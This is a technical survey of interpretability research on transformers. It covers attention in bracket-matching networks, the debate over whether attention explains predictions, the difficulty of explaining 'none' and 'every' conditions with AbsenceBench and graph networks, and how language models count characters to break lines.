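This network's output can depend on the order of the brackets even though its attention is uniform, because of causal masking. For example, the square bracket gets depth 2 in ([ and depth 1 in [(. Order affects the values that the second layer averages, but not the attention weights. The start token is also necessary, because averages alone cannot distinguish ( from ((, just as they could not distinguish 10 from 1100.

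### The balance condition

Many other attention patterns would also work. Wen and colleagues looked for a condition that all of them must meet, in two-layer networks whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each token. Let s(r, j) be the attention score that a reading position r gives to position j, and let o and c be an opening bracket and its closing partner. The balance condition is that

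s(r, o) − s(r, c) is the same for every closing bracket r

Softmax turns the difference between two scores into a ratio of weights. For o and c to cancel, the ratio of their weights must be the same for every closing bracket that attends to them. Suppose o always gets twice the weight of c. Value vectors of v for o and −2v for c then cancel once weighted. If another closing bracket gave o three times the weight of c, the pair would leave 3v − 2v = v.

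Uniform attention meets the condition because all its scores are zero. A head that gives every opening bracket two or ten times the weight of every closing bracket also meets it.

The proof that balance is necessary resembles the pumping lemma, a standard argument about formal languages that repeats part of a string. It starts with a string that ends in a closing bracket and still has a bracket open. Inserting β extra matched pairs earlier in the string does not change which closing bracket may come next. Before normalization, the attention output is

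u + βS

where u comes from the original string and S from one inserted pair. Layer normalization rescales this sum to length one. If S is not zero, the result approaches S/‖S‖ as β grows, and the information in u disappears.

For example, let u be (1, 0) if the open bracket is square and (−1, 0) if it is round, and let S be (0, 0.1). After 1,000 inserted pairs, the normalized vectors are about (0.01, 1) and (−0.01, 1). No continuous feed-forward network can keep separating them as more pairs arrive, so S must be zero. The weighted value vectors of o and c must then be opposite and equally long, which gives

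s(r, o) − s(r, c) = ln(‖v_c‖/‖v_o‖)

The right side does not depend on r, so the balance condition follows. The proof assumes that layer normalization has no ε and that subtracting the mean does not turn any value vector into zero.

Balance is sufficient only if the rest of the network can use it. Wen and colleagues' proof requires the first layer's vectors to be linearly independent at each depth, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. It also uses a six-layer feed-forward network after attention, instead of the standard two layers. The proof does not apply to the standard GPT layer, which adds a position's own vector to the attention output before normalizing. In a long balanced string, that output shrinks toward zero relative to the position's vector.

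The theorem also leaves out networks whose second layer has information about token positions. The networks it does cover therefore can't have exact stack-like attention. In ()(), the last bracket should attend to the third, but the first has the same type and depth as the third, so the second layer has to give both the same weight. Yao and colleagues' network can separate them because it has positional encodings.

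Wen and colleagues also proved an approximate version for strings of a fixed length N, in which a matched pair's relative effect must shrink at least as fast as 1/N. This version holds only if the network's average error is extremely small. For 40 brackets of two types, with equal chances of opening and closing, the limit is a small constant times 10⁻⁴⁸. The result therefore describes ideal solutions better than it describes trained networks.

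### Why one weight matrix cannot identify a network

Wen and colleagues also prove a theorem about weights rather than attention. Pruning a transformer means setting some of its weights to zero and leaving the others unchanged. If a transformer with random weights is wide enough and has 4L layers, then with high probability it can be pruned to closely approximate any given transformer with L layers and weights of limited size.

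The proof uses 2L layers to imitate the target and makes the other 2L pass their input through unchanged. These idle layers can go anywhere in the stack, so any weight matrix an analyst picks could belong to one of them, and two pruned networks with completely different functions could share that exact matrix.

This argument is about which networks can exist, and language models are not trained by pruning random networks. It shows that examining a single matrix cannot guarantee that we identify the computation correctly, but it does not show that single matrices are usually uninformative. It is also not an obstacle to whole-circuit analysis, which follows a computation through all the parts involved.

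### What trained networks do

Early evidence favored stack-like attention. In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) trained two-layer networks with four heads on strings of up to 50 brackets. They counted attention as compatible with a stack if, for each closing bracket they checked, at least one head gave its highest weight to the last unmatched opening bracket. Networks with a start token were perfectly compatible at the lengths used in training.

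The same study also contains a counterexample. With two bracket types, networks without a start token had almost no compatibility, even on strings of 40 to 50 brackets, where their accuracy was close to perfect. But on strings of 76 to 100 brackets, they got 15% completely right, compared with 93% for networks with the start token. Stack-like attention may have helped, but the start token could have improved the attention and the accuracy independently.

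Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All the networks were at least 97% accurate at predicting a closing bracket from the brackets before it. Most of the learned attention patterns were not stack-like, although the paper gives no count. Networks whose attention was fixed to be uniform were more than 99% accurate.

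The two studies are compatible. Ebrahimi and colleagues' networks had four heads, any of which could produce the stack-like pattern, while Wen and colleagues' had only one. Some of Wen and colleagues' networks also had the restricted first layer that rules out exact stack-like attention, so they are weak evidence of how often it would otherwise appear. The networks with ordinary first layers are better evidence, and their patterns were often not stack-like either. The studies show that accurate networks do not need stack-like attention, but they do not establish how rare it is.

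Wen and colleagues measured how much attention differed between training runs by summing the squared differences between two attention maps. They averaged this sum over 40 random initializations, using a string of four nested pairs of square brackets followed by four nested pairs of round brackets.

| Networks compared | Average variation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary first layer, with positional encoding | 2.20 |
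| Ordinary first layer, no positional encoding | 2.27 |
| Restricted first layer | 0.24 |
| Randomly generated attention patterns | 2.85 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that different runs learn very different attention, because 2.20 is close to 2.85. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because random patterns spread their weight widely and so resemble one another. Two maps that always put all their weight on different positions would score about 30 on this string.

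Further experiments on random strings of 19 brackets, with a slightly different architecture, give stronger evidence. Random patterns scored 3.33, second layers between 5 and 9, and third layers about 24 to 26. First layers scored at most 0.23, and in the three-layer networks their attention was close to uniform. Such attention would suit computing a running tally of depth, as the first layer does in Yao and colleagues' design.

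Wen and colleagues then tried to train networks to meet the balance condition. They put up to four nested pairs of brackets in front of a string and penalized the network if its outputs changed. This reduced violations and improved accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. With ordinary training, networks with larger violations tended to do worse on long strings. But this correlation disappeared when the test strings could end with brackets still open, even though the penalty still helped. The penalty directly trains the network's outputs to ignore completed pairs, so better attention may not fully explain the improvement.

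Clear attention patterns can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained four-layer networks to copy bracket strings, and the networks did so with more than 96% accuracy. In one network, a layer attended mainly to closing brackets. But the network can copy a string without using attention, because each position carries its own token forward.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

These results are relevant to a dispute that began in 2019 about a different kind of network, in which a recurrent encoder reads a text in both directions and an attention layer then averages the encoder's vectors to make a prediction.

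Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention can explain a prediction only if it agrees with other measures of importance and if very different attention would change the prediction. Neither condition held consistently. The rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 on movie reviews and about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball. The effect of deleting a word generally agreed much better with gradients than with attention.

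Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative attention weights that barely changed the output. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed at 0.01. The two words can't both be the main reason for that prediction. They suspected that the encoder was responsible, because it mixes information from the whole text into every vector, so a weight on one position applies to information from many words. With a simple encoder that handled each word separately, the correlation on movie reviews rose to about 0.65. Transformers mix information in a similar way after their first layer, so this part of the argument also applies to them.

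Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace obtained the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the attention separately for each text and kept the rest of the network fixed. A trained network computes its attention from the text, and Jain and Wallace had not shown that any network would compute the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

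They therefore trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention. This worked, though the attention was less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. On movie reviews, one such network matched the original's accuracy while its attention differed from the original's by an average of 0.41, where the maximum possible difference is 0.69.

The original attention still contained useful information. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed attention weights to a simple model that processed each word without using its neighbors. On movie reviews, the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with weights from a more extreme imitator. The original weights also did clearly better than the imitator's on two of the other three tasks and tied with them on the third.

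Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection doesn't apply to the bracket networks, because each is a complete network that computes its own attention. But these networks don't show that attention maps are misleading for every network. If one network looks up the top of the stack and another cancels completed pairs, their maps should differ. The uniform network is a harder case for defenders of attention, since its map stays the same while its answers change.

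Wiegreffe and Pinter might reply that brackets are an unfair test. They excluded two news tasks because uniform attention did almost as well as learned attention, writing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The same rule would exclude bracket prediction. The rule is sensible for choosing experiments but less helpful for inspecting a finished model. Retraining with uniform attention shows whether the task requires learned attention, but it doesn't show whether the finished model relies on it.

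*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposes using saliency methods rather than attention whenever the goal is to score the importance of input tokens. Testing inputs works better for the bracket example. Changing the [ in [()() to a ( changes the next closing bracket from ] to ), while changing both brackets of a completed pair to square ones does not affect it. The test identifies the decisive bracket in both the stack-like network and the uniform one, but it cannot distinguish the two networks because it gives the same result for both.

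### Newer tests

Recent work has moved from classifiers to models that generate text. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) redirects 16 to 24% of the attention in GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA-3.2 models and tests whether behavior changes in the predicted direction. This is a more direct test than a correlation with saliency scores, but the largest model has only about 3 billion parameters.

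*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also describes near-uniform attention, in a model trained on code-like text with most of its weights at zero. The model tracks how deeply lists are nested. One head has almost constant keys, so it averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole context, and a later head compares the result with a threshold. The first head's attention map would show almost no pattern, even though that head does the counting. An attack that exploits the averaging also worked on ordinary models of similar ability, so the mechanism is probably not unique to sparse models.

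*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) recovered a short program from a one-layer model for one bracket type nested up to two deep. The program matched the model's 100% accuracy. The paper connects the model's attention to the unbalanced patterns described by Wen and colleagues, which can work at limited lengths but may fail on much longer strings.

Attention maps can still suggest the right algorithm. *From Black Box to Bijection* (2025) studied a small transformer that learned the zeta map, a rule from combinatorics that turns one balanced string into another. As the model wrote its output, its attention started at the deepest level of the input and moved through neighboring positions, skipping one of the two symbols entirely. This resembled a known procedure called the sweep map. The resemblance was only a hypothesis, so the researchers tested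 it by removing attention to the skipped symbols, and used probes to confirm that the model had computed the level of each position. Attention was informative here because the model selected particular positions at each step.

Larger language models may have no single bracket algorithm. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters and found that many attention heads and neurons make their own predictions about the next bracket. Some are reliable over a wide range of inputs and others promote wrong tokens, and the model makes an error when the unreliable ones outweigh the reliable ones. A steering method based on this finding raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100%. An attention map of one reliable head could therefore look right on a string where the model gets the answer wrong.

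## "None" and "every": conditions that point to no single position

In the bracket networks, one open bracket determined which closing bracket could come next, even where the attention map didn't show it. Some answers aren't determined by any single position. If a checker finds that a copied poem has no missing lines, or that every node in a graph is red, no single line or node accounts for the answer. An "at least one" claim is easier to explain, because one example proves it.

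### How many positions settle an answer

A set of positions is sufficient for an answer if the tokens there guarantee that answer, whatever the other positions contain. The set is minimal if removing any position would lose the guarantee. The table gives the size of the minimal sufficient sets for four questions about five-bit strings, with the number of such sets in brackets.

| Question | 10110 | 11111 | 00000 |
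|---|---|---|---|
| Is there at least one 1? (OR) | yes: 1 position (3 sets) | yes: 1 position (5 sets) | no: 5 positions (1 set) |
| Are all the bits 1? (AND) | no: 1 position (2 sets) | yes: 5 positions (1 set) | no: 1 position (5 sets) |
| Do the 1s outnumber the 0s? (majority) | yes: 3 positions (1 set) | yes: 3 positions (10 sets) | no: 3 positions (10 sets) |
| Is the number of 1s odd? (parity) | yes: 5 positions (1 set) | yes: 5 positions (1 set) | no: 5 positions (1 set) |

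"There are no 1s" is true exactly when "there is at least one 1" is false, so proving it for the string 00000 requires checking all five positions.

On 10110, the minimal sufficient sets differ for all four questions, whereas Shapley values with a baseline of zeros were the same for three of them. But an explanation that shows only one set can mislead when there are many. If 520 of 1,001 members vote yes, any 501 of those votes guarantee the majority, and there are more than 10³⁴ ways to choose them. Highlighting a set that contains every position also reveals little about the rule. For example, AND and parity both need all five bits on 11111, so the highlighting would be the same for both.

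Saliency maps have a similar problem with "none". For the question "are there no 1s?", the Shapley map of 00000 is blank with a baseline of zeros and assigns 0.19 to every bit with a fair-coin baseline. The problem is worse in ordinary text, because a missing word has no position to score.

A blank map can be informative if a network has learned to produce one when an object is absent. *PROVE* (2026) describes a system that looks for an object in an image and gives each patch two scores, one for belonging to the object and one for belonging to the background. If the object is absent, training pushes both scores back to their default value in every patch. The system judges the object absent only if the highest total in any patch is low, which is an "every" condition because every patch must then have a low total. A blank saliency map of an ordinary network has no fixed meaning, since large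 effects may have canceled, as they do for parity.

### AbsenceBench: finding what is missing

Language models have had trouble identifying text missing from a document even when they were given the original. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The 4,302 tests used poems, number sequences and pull requests (proposed changes to computer code), and averaged about 5,000 tokens. The score, F1, penalizes both failing to list missing text and listing text that wasn't missing, so a model could not do well by repeating the whole original.

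Average scores ranged from 14.7 for Mixtral-8x7B to 71.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash with written reasoning. Gemini scored 95.4 on number sequences and 87.3 on poetry, but only 30.9 on pull requests, where no model exceeded 40. Reasoning raised Gemini's average from 63.6 to 71.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 66.9 to 69.6. A short conventional program could solve all the tests.

Fu and colleagues then tested three of the models on two variations of the task. In one, they marked every gap with the text "<missing line>". In the other, they inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, and asked the models to find the additions.

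| Model and text | Missing lines | Missing lines, gaps marked | Inserted lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, poetry | 73.5 | 87.4 | 99.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pull requests | 35.7 | 64.9 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, poetry | 30.2 | 50.4 | 99.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, pull requests | 31.3 | 46.8 | 92.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, poetry | 32.8 | 60.7 | 99.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, pull requests | 29.0 | 46.8 | 86.2 |

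These models are now old, and in June 2026 the benchmark's official page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only the original 14. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing benchmarks, reports a rerun that scored 98.6 on poetry, compared with 72.7 in the original paper. Differences between the rebuilt test and the original may explain part of the increase, but AbsenceBench is no longer good evidence that the best models fail at this task.

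### Is there really nothing to attend to?

Fu and colleagues suggest that the models struggled because attention works by matching queries to keys, and a gap has no key. If so, attention maps would be of little use for explaining answers about absence. The improvement with marked gaps is only weak evidence for this idea, because markers also show where the gaps are and how many there are, which would help any reader, whether or not it uses attention. GPT-4.1-mini still scored only 50.4 on poetry with every gap marked, so the lack of a key can't be the whole problem.

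The comparison with inserted lines is also less direct than it looks, because the instructions told the models that the extra lines were related to Harry Potter. A model could therefore find them by topic without comparing the two documents. Inserting lines from another poem by the same poet would have been a fairer test.

Fu and colleagues also found that models did worse when fewer lines were missing. They suspect that a long gap lets a model copy out several lines in a row, while scattered gaps keep interrupting it. The way F1 is calculated may also lower scores when few lines are missing. Suppose a model finds 80% of the missing lines and wrongly reports 5% of the others. In a 100-line poem, its F1 is 0.71 if 10 lines are missing and 0.86 if 50 are.

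The missing line does have a position, because it is still in the original document. Suppose the original is A B C D and the copy is A B D. A network that counts tokens by comparing them, as in the histogram task, can process both together and detect any token that occurs only once. With the hand-built softmax weights described there, C puts 0.238 of its attention on the start token, while A, B and D each put 0.207 there. The attention weights therefore reveal the absence, but through the weight on the start token.

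Language models that generate text need a different method, because the lines of the original cannot attend to a copy that comes later. Such a model could detect the missing C at D, which follows B in the copy but C in the original. A map could then highlight D in the copy and C in the original. AbsenceBench measured only the models' answers, so it does not show whether any of them worked this way.

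Attention heads in GPT-2 small respond to the absence of words. Friedman and colleagues found that many internal features depend on one token attending to another, and that a third token can draw this attention away. The word "twitter" draws attention away from the pair behind one feature, so that feature is more active when "twitter" is absent. The attention map of a text without "twitter" has no entry for the word, so a reader would have no reason to think its absence matters.

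### Checking for omissions one item at a time

Omissions are a practical concern when one model reviews another's work. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested models that compare AI-written clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. Each of their 500 pairs of notes had one correct note and one with a single error. Across eight designs, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94% of pairs if it contained an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63% if a fact was missing, compared with 50% for guessing. Different wording, voting and automatic prompt optimization did not solve the problem.

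Breaking up the question helped. One method listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. It detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of correct notes. A single prompt that carried out the same steps detected 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both still missed most of the notes with omissions, but breaking up the question also makes an answer easier to explain. "Does the note contain every fact?" becomes a series of questions such as "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" A map can highlight the passage if the allergy is mentioned, and if it isn't, the question identifies what is missing.

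Listing the items is harder when the input does not contain them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested models that review lists of acceptable answers. When two correct answers were missing, the models found them only 10 to 15% of the time, yet they suggested about one addition per list even when nothing was missing. In this task, the missing answers are not in the input, so no map could highlight them.

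A search that finds nothing also justifies a "no" only if it covered everything relevant. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) is a benchmark in which models choose between a definite "no" and "unknown" in such cases. For example, a guest list must be complete for a missing name to prove that the person was not invited. A useful map might therefore highlight the words "complete list", which are evidence about the search rather than about the person.

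### Networks that highlight part of a graph

Some networks produce their own highlights. A graph neural network works on nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and updates each node using information from its neighbors. In a self-explainable version, one part of the network selects a piece of the graph, called a subgraph, and another part predicts from it alone. Training rewards accurate predictions and small subgraphs.

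*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two common types of training, assuming a perfectly accurate network that either keeps or drops each edge entirely. Under these assumptions, both give the highest reward to the smallest subgraph that produces the same answer on its own. A minimal sufficient set is stricter, because the answer must also stay the same whichever parts of the rest of the graph are put back.

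The two coincide when the question is whether something exists and the answer is yes. If a molecule contains a certain kind of ring, that ring is enough to show it, whatever the other atoms are. Highlighting works well for the many practical tasks that depend on finding such a pattern.

With "every", the selection can become too small. In a graph of three red nodes, one red node on its own satisfies both "some node is red" and "every node is red", so the same highlight could explain either rule. A minimal sufficient set for "every node is red" has to include the color of every node, because any hidden node could be blue.

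Azzolin and colleagues prove a similar result for the rules "there is an edge" and "every node has an edge". For a triangle, the smallest subgraph that gets a "yes" is a single edge under either rule. But putting the third node back without its edges makes the second rule fail, so that rule's minimal sufficient sets contain two edges. The two rules have the same smallest subgraphs on every graph where they give the same answer, so collecting highlights from more graphs does not help to tell them apart.

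An explanation for a "no" can also highlight the wrong node. Suppose a graph has three nodes and one edge, which leaves one node isolated. That node makes "every node has an edge" false. However, any of the three nodes is isolated when taken out of the graph by itself, so a network trained in this way could highlight any of them.

Minimal sufficient sets would avoid these confusions, and the full collection of them is enough to reconstruct a logical formula. But a single set can be very large. An edge touches two nodes, so proving that all 100 nodes of a graph have an edge takes at least 50 edges. If the graph is a star, with one center joined to 99 other nodes, it takes all 99. Finding the sets is also impractical in general, because it may require running the network on every possible subgraph, and a graph with 50 edges has more than 10¹⁵ of them.

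### Adding a short rule

Azzolin and colleagues therefore combined a self-explainable network with a second channel, called the rule channel here. This channel is a simple linear model that sums the features of all the nodes and compares weighted totals with a threshold. A small third component learns how much to use each channel. The table shows accuracy for one of their base networks, with and without the rule channel, on three artificial tasks. The altered graphs were larger than the training graphs or had a different structure.

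| Task | Highlighting only | Both channels available | Channel the model used | Two altered sets, highlighting only | Two altered sets, both available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there at least as many red nodes as blue? | 99% | 100% | rule | 97%, 85% | 99%, 100% |
| Is there a cycle and at least two red nodes? | 95% | 100% | both | 55%, 75% | 93%, 98% |
| Which of three patterns does the graph contain? | 93% | 93% | highlighting | 65%, 62% | 82%, 43% |

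The first task is a majority vote. The ordinary self-explainable networks solved it almost perfectly, but their highlights had no clear pattern. In one of them, most edges scored close to 0.3, the default value set for training. The rule channel learned the correct rule, which is to compare the number of red nodes with the number of blue nodes.

In the second task, the rule channel learned a threshold of 1.23 red nodes on average, which in whole nodes means at least two. The highlighting channel could then be used mainly for the cycle. The third task needed no rule, and the combined model did much worse on one of that task's altered sets, so the extra channel doesn't always help.

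On five real datasets, accuracy was about the same with and without the extra channel. In one, which labels chemical compounds by their activity against HIV, the model could classify almost perfectly by checking whether a compound had at most about 13 atoms. This limit is a "none" condition because it requires that there be no more atoms, and highlighting a few atoms could not express it.

The linear model can also represent "every node is red" by checking that the number of non-red nodes is zero. It cannot represent parity, which changes with every additional node, or "every node has an edge" if the node features do not include edges. The rule channel therefore does not solve Azzolin and colleagues' main example.

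### Logical rules for networks that average

*Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) also checks rules, but against a whole network instead of one prediction. It covers networks that average over each node's neighbors and have no negative weights. A rule is called sound if the network predicts the rule's conclusion whenever the rule's conditions hold.

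Such a network can test whether at least half of a node's neighbors have some property. First-order logic, which builds statements from "some", "every", "and", "or" and "not", cannot define this condition, so no set of rules in that logic can match the network exactly.

Averaging also limits which simpler rules can be sound. Suppose the network labels anyone with at least three employed friends as "solvent", however many other friends they have. Adding 1,000 friends about whom nothing is recorded lowers the employed share to about 0.3%, and adding more brings it closer to zero. Because the network's score changes smoothly with this share, the network must also give the label to someone with a single friend about whom nothing is recorded. The rule about three employed friends is therefore a special case of "anyone with a friend is solvent". Morris and Horrocks prove that the same is true of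 every sound rule in a broad class whose conclusions remain true as facts are added.

Morris and Horrocks explain individual predictions with longer rules that describe a node's surroundings and add that it has no further neighbors. This "none" condition is necessary because another neighbor could dilute the average over neighbors. On an artificial university database, these rules had an average of 25 conditions. When they tried short rules first and used the long ones only if no short rule worked, the average fell to 11 conditions. Short rules explained all but about 22 of 1,990 correct predictions.

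Some of the short rules revealed mistakes that the accuracy figures did not show. One network had learned that everything in the database is a publication, although this type of network was 91.5% accurate overall. Morris and Horrocks attribute this rule to the publications in the database having no incoming links. A network without negative weights cannot use the lack of links as evidence. Extra links can lower a node's score by diluting an average, but never below the score it would have with no links. So if a node with no links and no recorded properties gets the label "publication", every other node must get it too.

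## Counting characters and items in large language models

Language models often continue text with a fixed line width, such as old emails, source code and court rulings. To predict a line break, a model needs to know how many characters the current line contains. Its input is a series of token numbers that do not show how long each token is, and the count depends on every token in the line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

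### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

In one test, the lines had at most 50 characters and the last one read "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, which leaves eight. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model predicts a line break. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits, and the model writes it.

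Each token's vector encodes the token's length, and the model starts by adding up these lengths with attention heads in its first two layers. Each head makes only a rough estimate of the character count. One head attends to the last line break for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the most recent four to eight tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so while this head attends to the line break, its output favors a count of about 16. When the line break is out of range, the output favors a higher count. The head also corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Together, five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

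Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of the variation. Ten internal features divide up this curve. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges widen as the count grows. The count is approximate at this stage, since probes trained to predict it exactly are typically off by about five characters.

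Attention can compare counts more easily when they are represented as points on a curve than as a single number that grows with the count. Attention compares vectors by multiplying them, and the product of two plain numbers is a poor measure of how close they are. With 42 characters in a 50-character line, the product is 2,100. In a 100-character line it is 4,200, although that line has far more room left. Points on a curve can be compared by rotation, much as turning a clock face by one hour moves every hour onto the next.

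To detect the end of a line, the model stores the line width at the line-break tokens, on a second curve. Certain attention heads, called boundary heads, shift the curve for the character count along itself until each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Before this step, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 means they point the same way. Gurnee and colleagues report that the similarity reaches nearly 1 inside a boundary head. The head therefore attends strongly to the last line break when the current line is almost full. Several boundary heads use different shifts, and their combined output gives the number of characters left in the line.

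The final step compares the space left on the line with the length of the most likely next word. In the model's late layers, these two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it does not. On real text, a simple version of this boundary ranked a place with a line break above a place without one 91% of the time.

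Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the activations. Deleting the six dimensions that hold the character count strongly affected the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the average activations for 42 characters with those for other counts changed whether the model broke the line. Changing the two dimensions that hold the remaining space also changed the prediction. These tests are strong evidence that the model uses the count, because they change the quantity without changing the text.

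Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width or how it handles words made of several tokens.

### What the attention maps leave out

Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the model they studied, attention outputs affect the character count four times as much as feed-forward networks do. The attention maps still do not show the count.

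A boundary head's attention map highlights the last line break when the line is nearly full. This shows where the head gets the line width, but not the width, which is in the activations at the line break, or the character count, which is in the activations at the current token. The head responds to the difference between the two, so a line with 42 of 50 characters and one with 92 of 100 should produce similar weights. One boundary head gives similar outputs even for 5 and 17 remaining characters, and the model needs the other heads to tell them apart. None of these maps shows whether the next word fits, because the model works that out later.

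The attention maps of the counting heads are also hard to interpret. The heads' attention weight on the line break depends mainly on how many tokens have followed it. But two lines with the same number of tokens can have quite different numbers of characters, and much of the information about character count is in the value vectors.

Saliency maps depend on how a token is removed. If a model counted characters perfectly, replacing "element" with another seven-letter word would leave the count at 42, so the map would assign no importance to the word's length. Deleting the word and its space would reduce the count to 34 and make room for "aluminum" on the line. Neither map would show that the model compares a character count with a line width.

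Attention maps helped explain one failure. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some counting heads, which normally attend from one line break to the previous one, sometimes attend to the characters @@ instead. In files that record changes to code, @@ marks a place where a new count might sensibly start. Inserting @@ into the "aluminum" text without changing the line length disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original text. The maps showed the heads attending to @@ as well as to the earlier line break.

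Gurnee and colleagues then tried 180 two-character insertions. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction, but a few, mostly related to code, substantially disrupted that prediction. Insertions that drew more attention away from the usual positions tended to have larger effects. The attention maps were useful here because the researchers already knew the function of these attention heads.

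### The same task in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same kind of count in downloadable models. It wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the line breaks, and trained linear probes to read the number of characters since the last break.

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best probe R² | Layer with the best probe |
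|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7%, depending on size | 0.36 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% across the Gemma 3 family | 0.49 | 18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 |

The stronger models again placed the counts in order along a smooth curve, so this part of the result is not unique to Claude. Size alone did not explain performance. The largest GPT-2 model got 19.7% of the line breaks right, while the smaller Pythia-410m got 63.8%. T-Tech suspects that the difference comes from how much wrapped text each model was trained on.

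The open models also differed from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a linear probe already reached an R² of 0.985 after the second layer. Their best probe was never in the first two layers. Their curves were also simpler, with three dimensions explaining at least 94% of the variation in every model except GPT-2.

The experimental design may explain some of this. T-Tech used only one line width, so the characters used and the characters left always added up to about 150. A probe that reads one can therefore read the other, and the best layers might hold the remaining space instead of the count. Gurnee and colleagues used widths from 15 to 150, which separates the two. T-Tech did not change any activations either, so its results do not show whether the models use what the probes read.

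Probes decoded the count about equally well from both Pythia models, but the larger model predicted line breaks far more accurately. Being able to decode the count from a model therefore does not guarantee that the model will answer correctly.

### How far current models can count

A character count that is off by one or two often still puts the line break in the right place, but an exact counting task requires the correct number. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many there were, without allowing them to use tools. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not.

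The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89. Accuracy stayed close to 100% up to the limit and then collapsed within a narrow range. Typical models can count short strings, but all of them fail at lengths that a person with a pencil or a one-line program could easily handle. The format also matters. One leading model counted to 89 when the letters were separated by commas, but only to 19 when they were separated by section signs.

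Written reasoning did not help overall. In 77 pairs, each comparing a model with and without reasoning, the median change in capacity was zero, although the models wrote about 224 times as many tokens with reasoning. Dai and Fan attribute this to the items being identical. A model can write "37", but nothing in the text marks which "a" was the 37th, so the written number does not show where to continue counting.

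The errors suggest that models can lose part of a count and keep the rest. Of the 47 errors Gemini 3.7 Flash made past its limit, 32 were exactly 100 too low. The model made the same kind of mistake when asked to write the number in words or with spaces between the digits, so the problem was probably not in how it wrote the number.

Dai and Fan also probed the layers of six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. For strings within a model's capacity, a probe in an early layer recovered the exact count 69 to 96% of the time. Beyond that capacity, no layer they examined held the exact count. The early-layer estimate still rose with the true number, though more slowly, while the last-layer estimate fell.

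Their causal tests show that a model may not use a count where that count is readable. Changing the readable count at the final token had almost no effect on the answer. Shifting the count at every item, starting from the middle layers, moved the answer in three of the six models.

They also tried activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They replaced the activations for the last eight to twelve items with those from a different string, left the text unchanged, and let the model continue with further items. The model continued exactly from the other string's count in 10 of 13 tests on gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 on gemma-4-26b and 7 of 18 on gpt-oss-120b. In these models, the activations at the most recent items seem to encode the running count.

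### Counts that do not reach the answer

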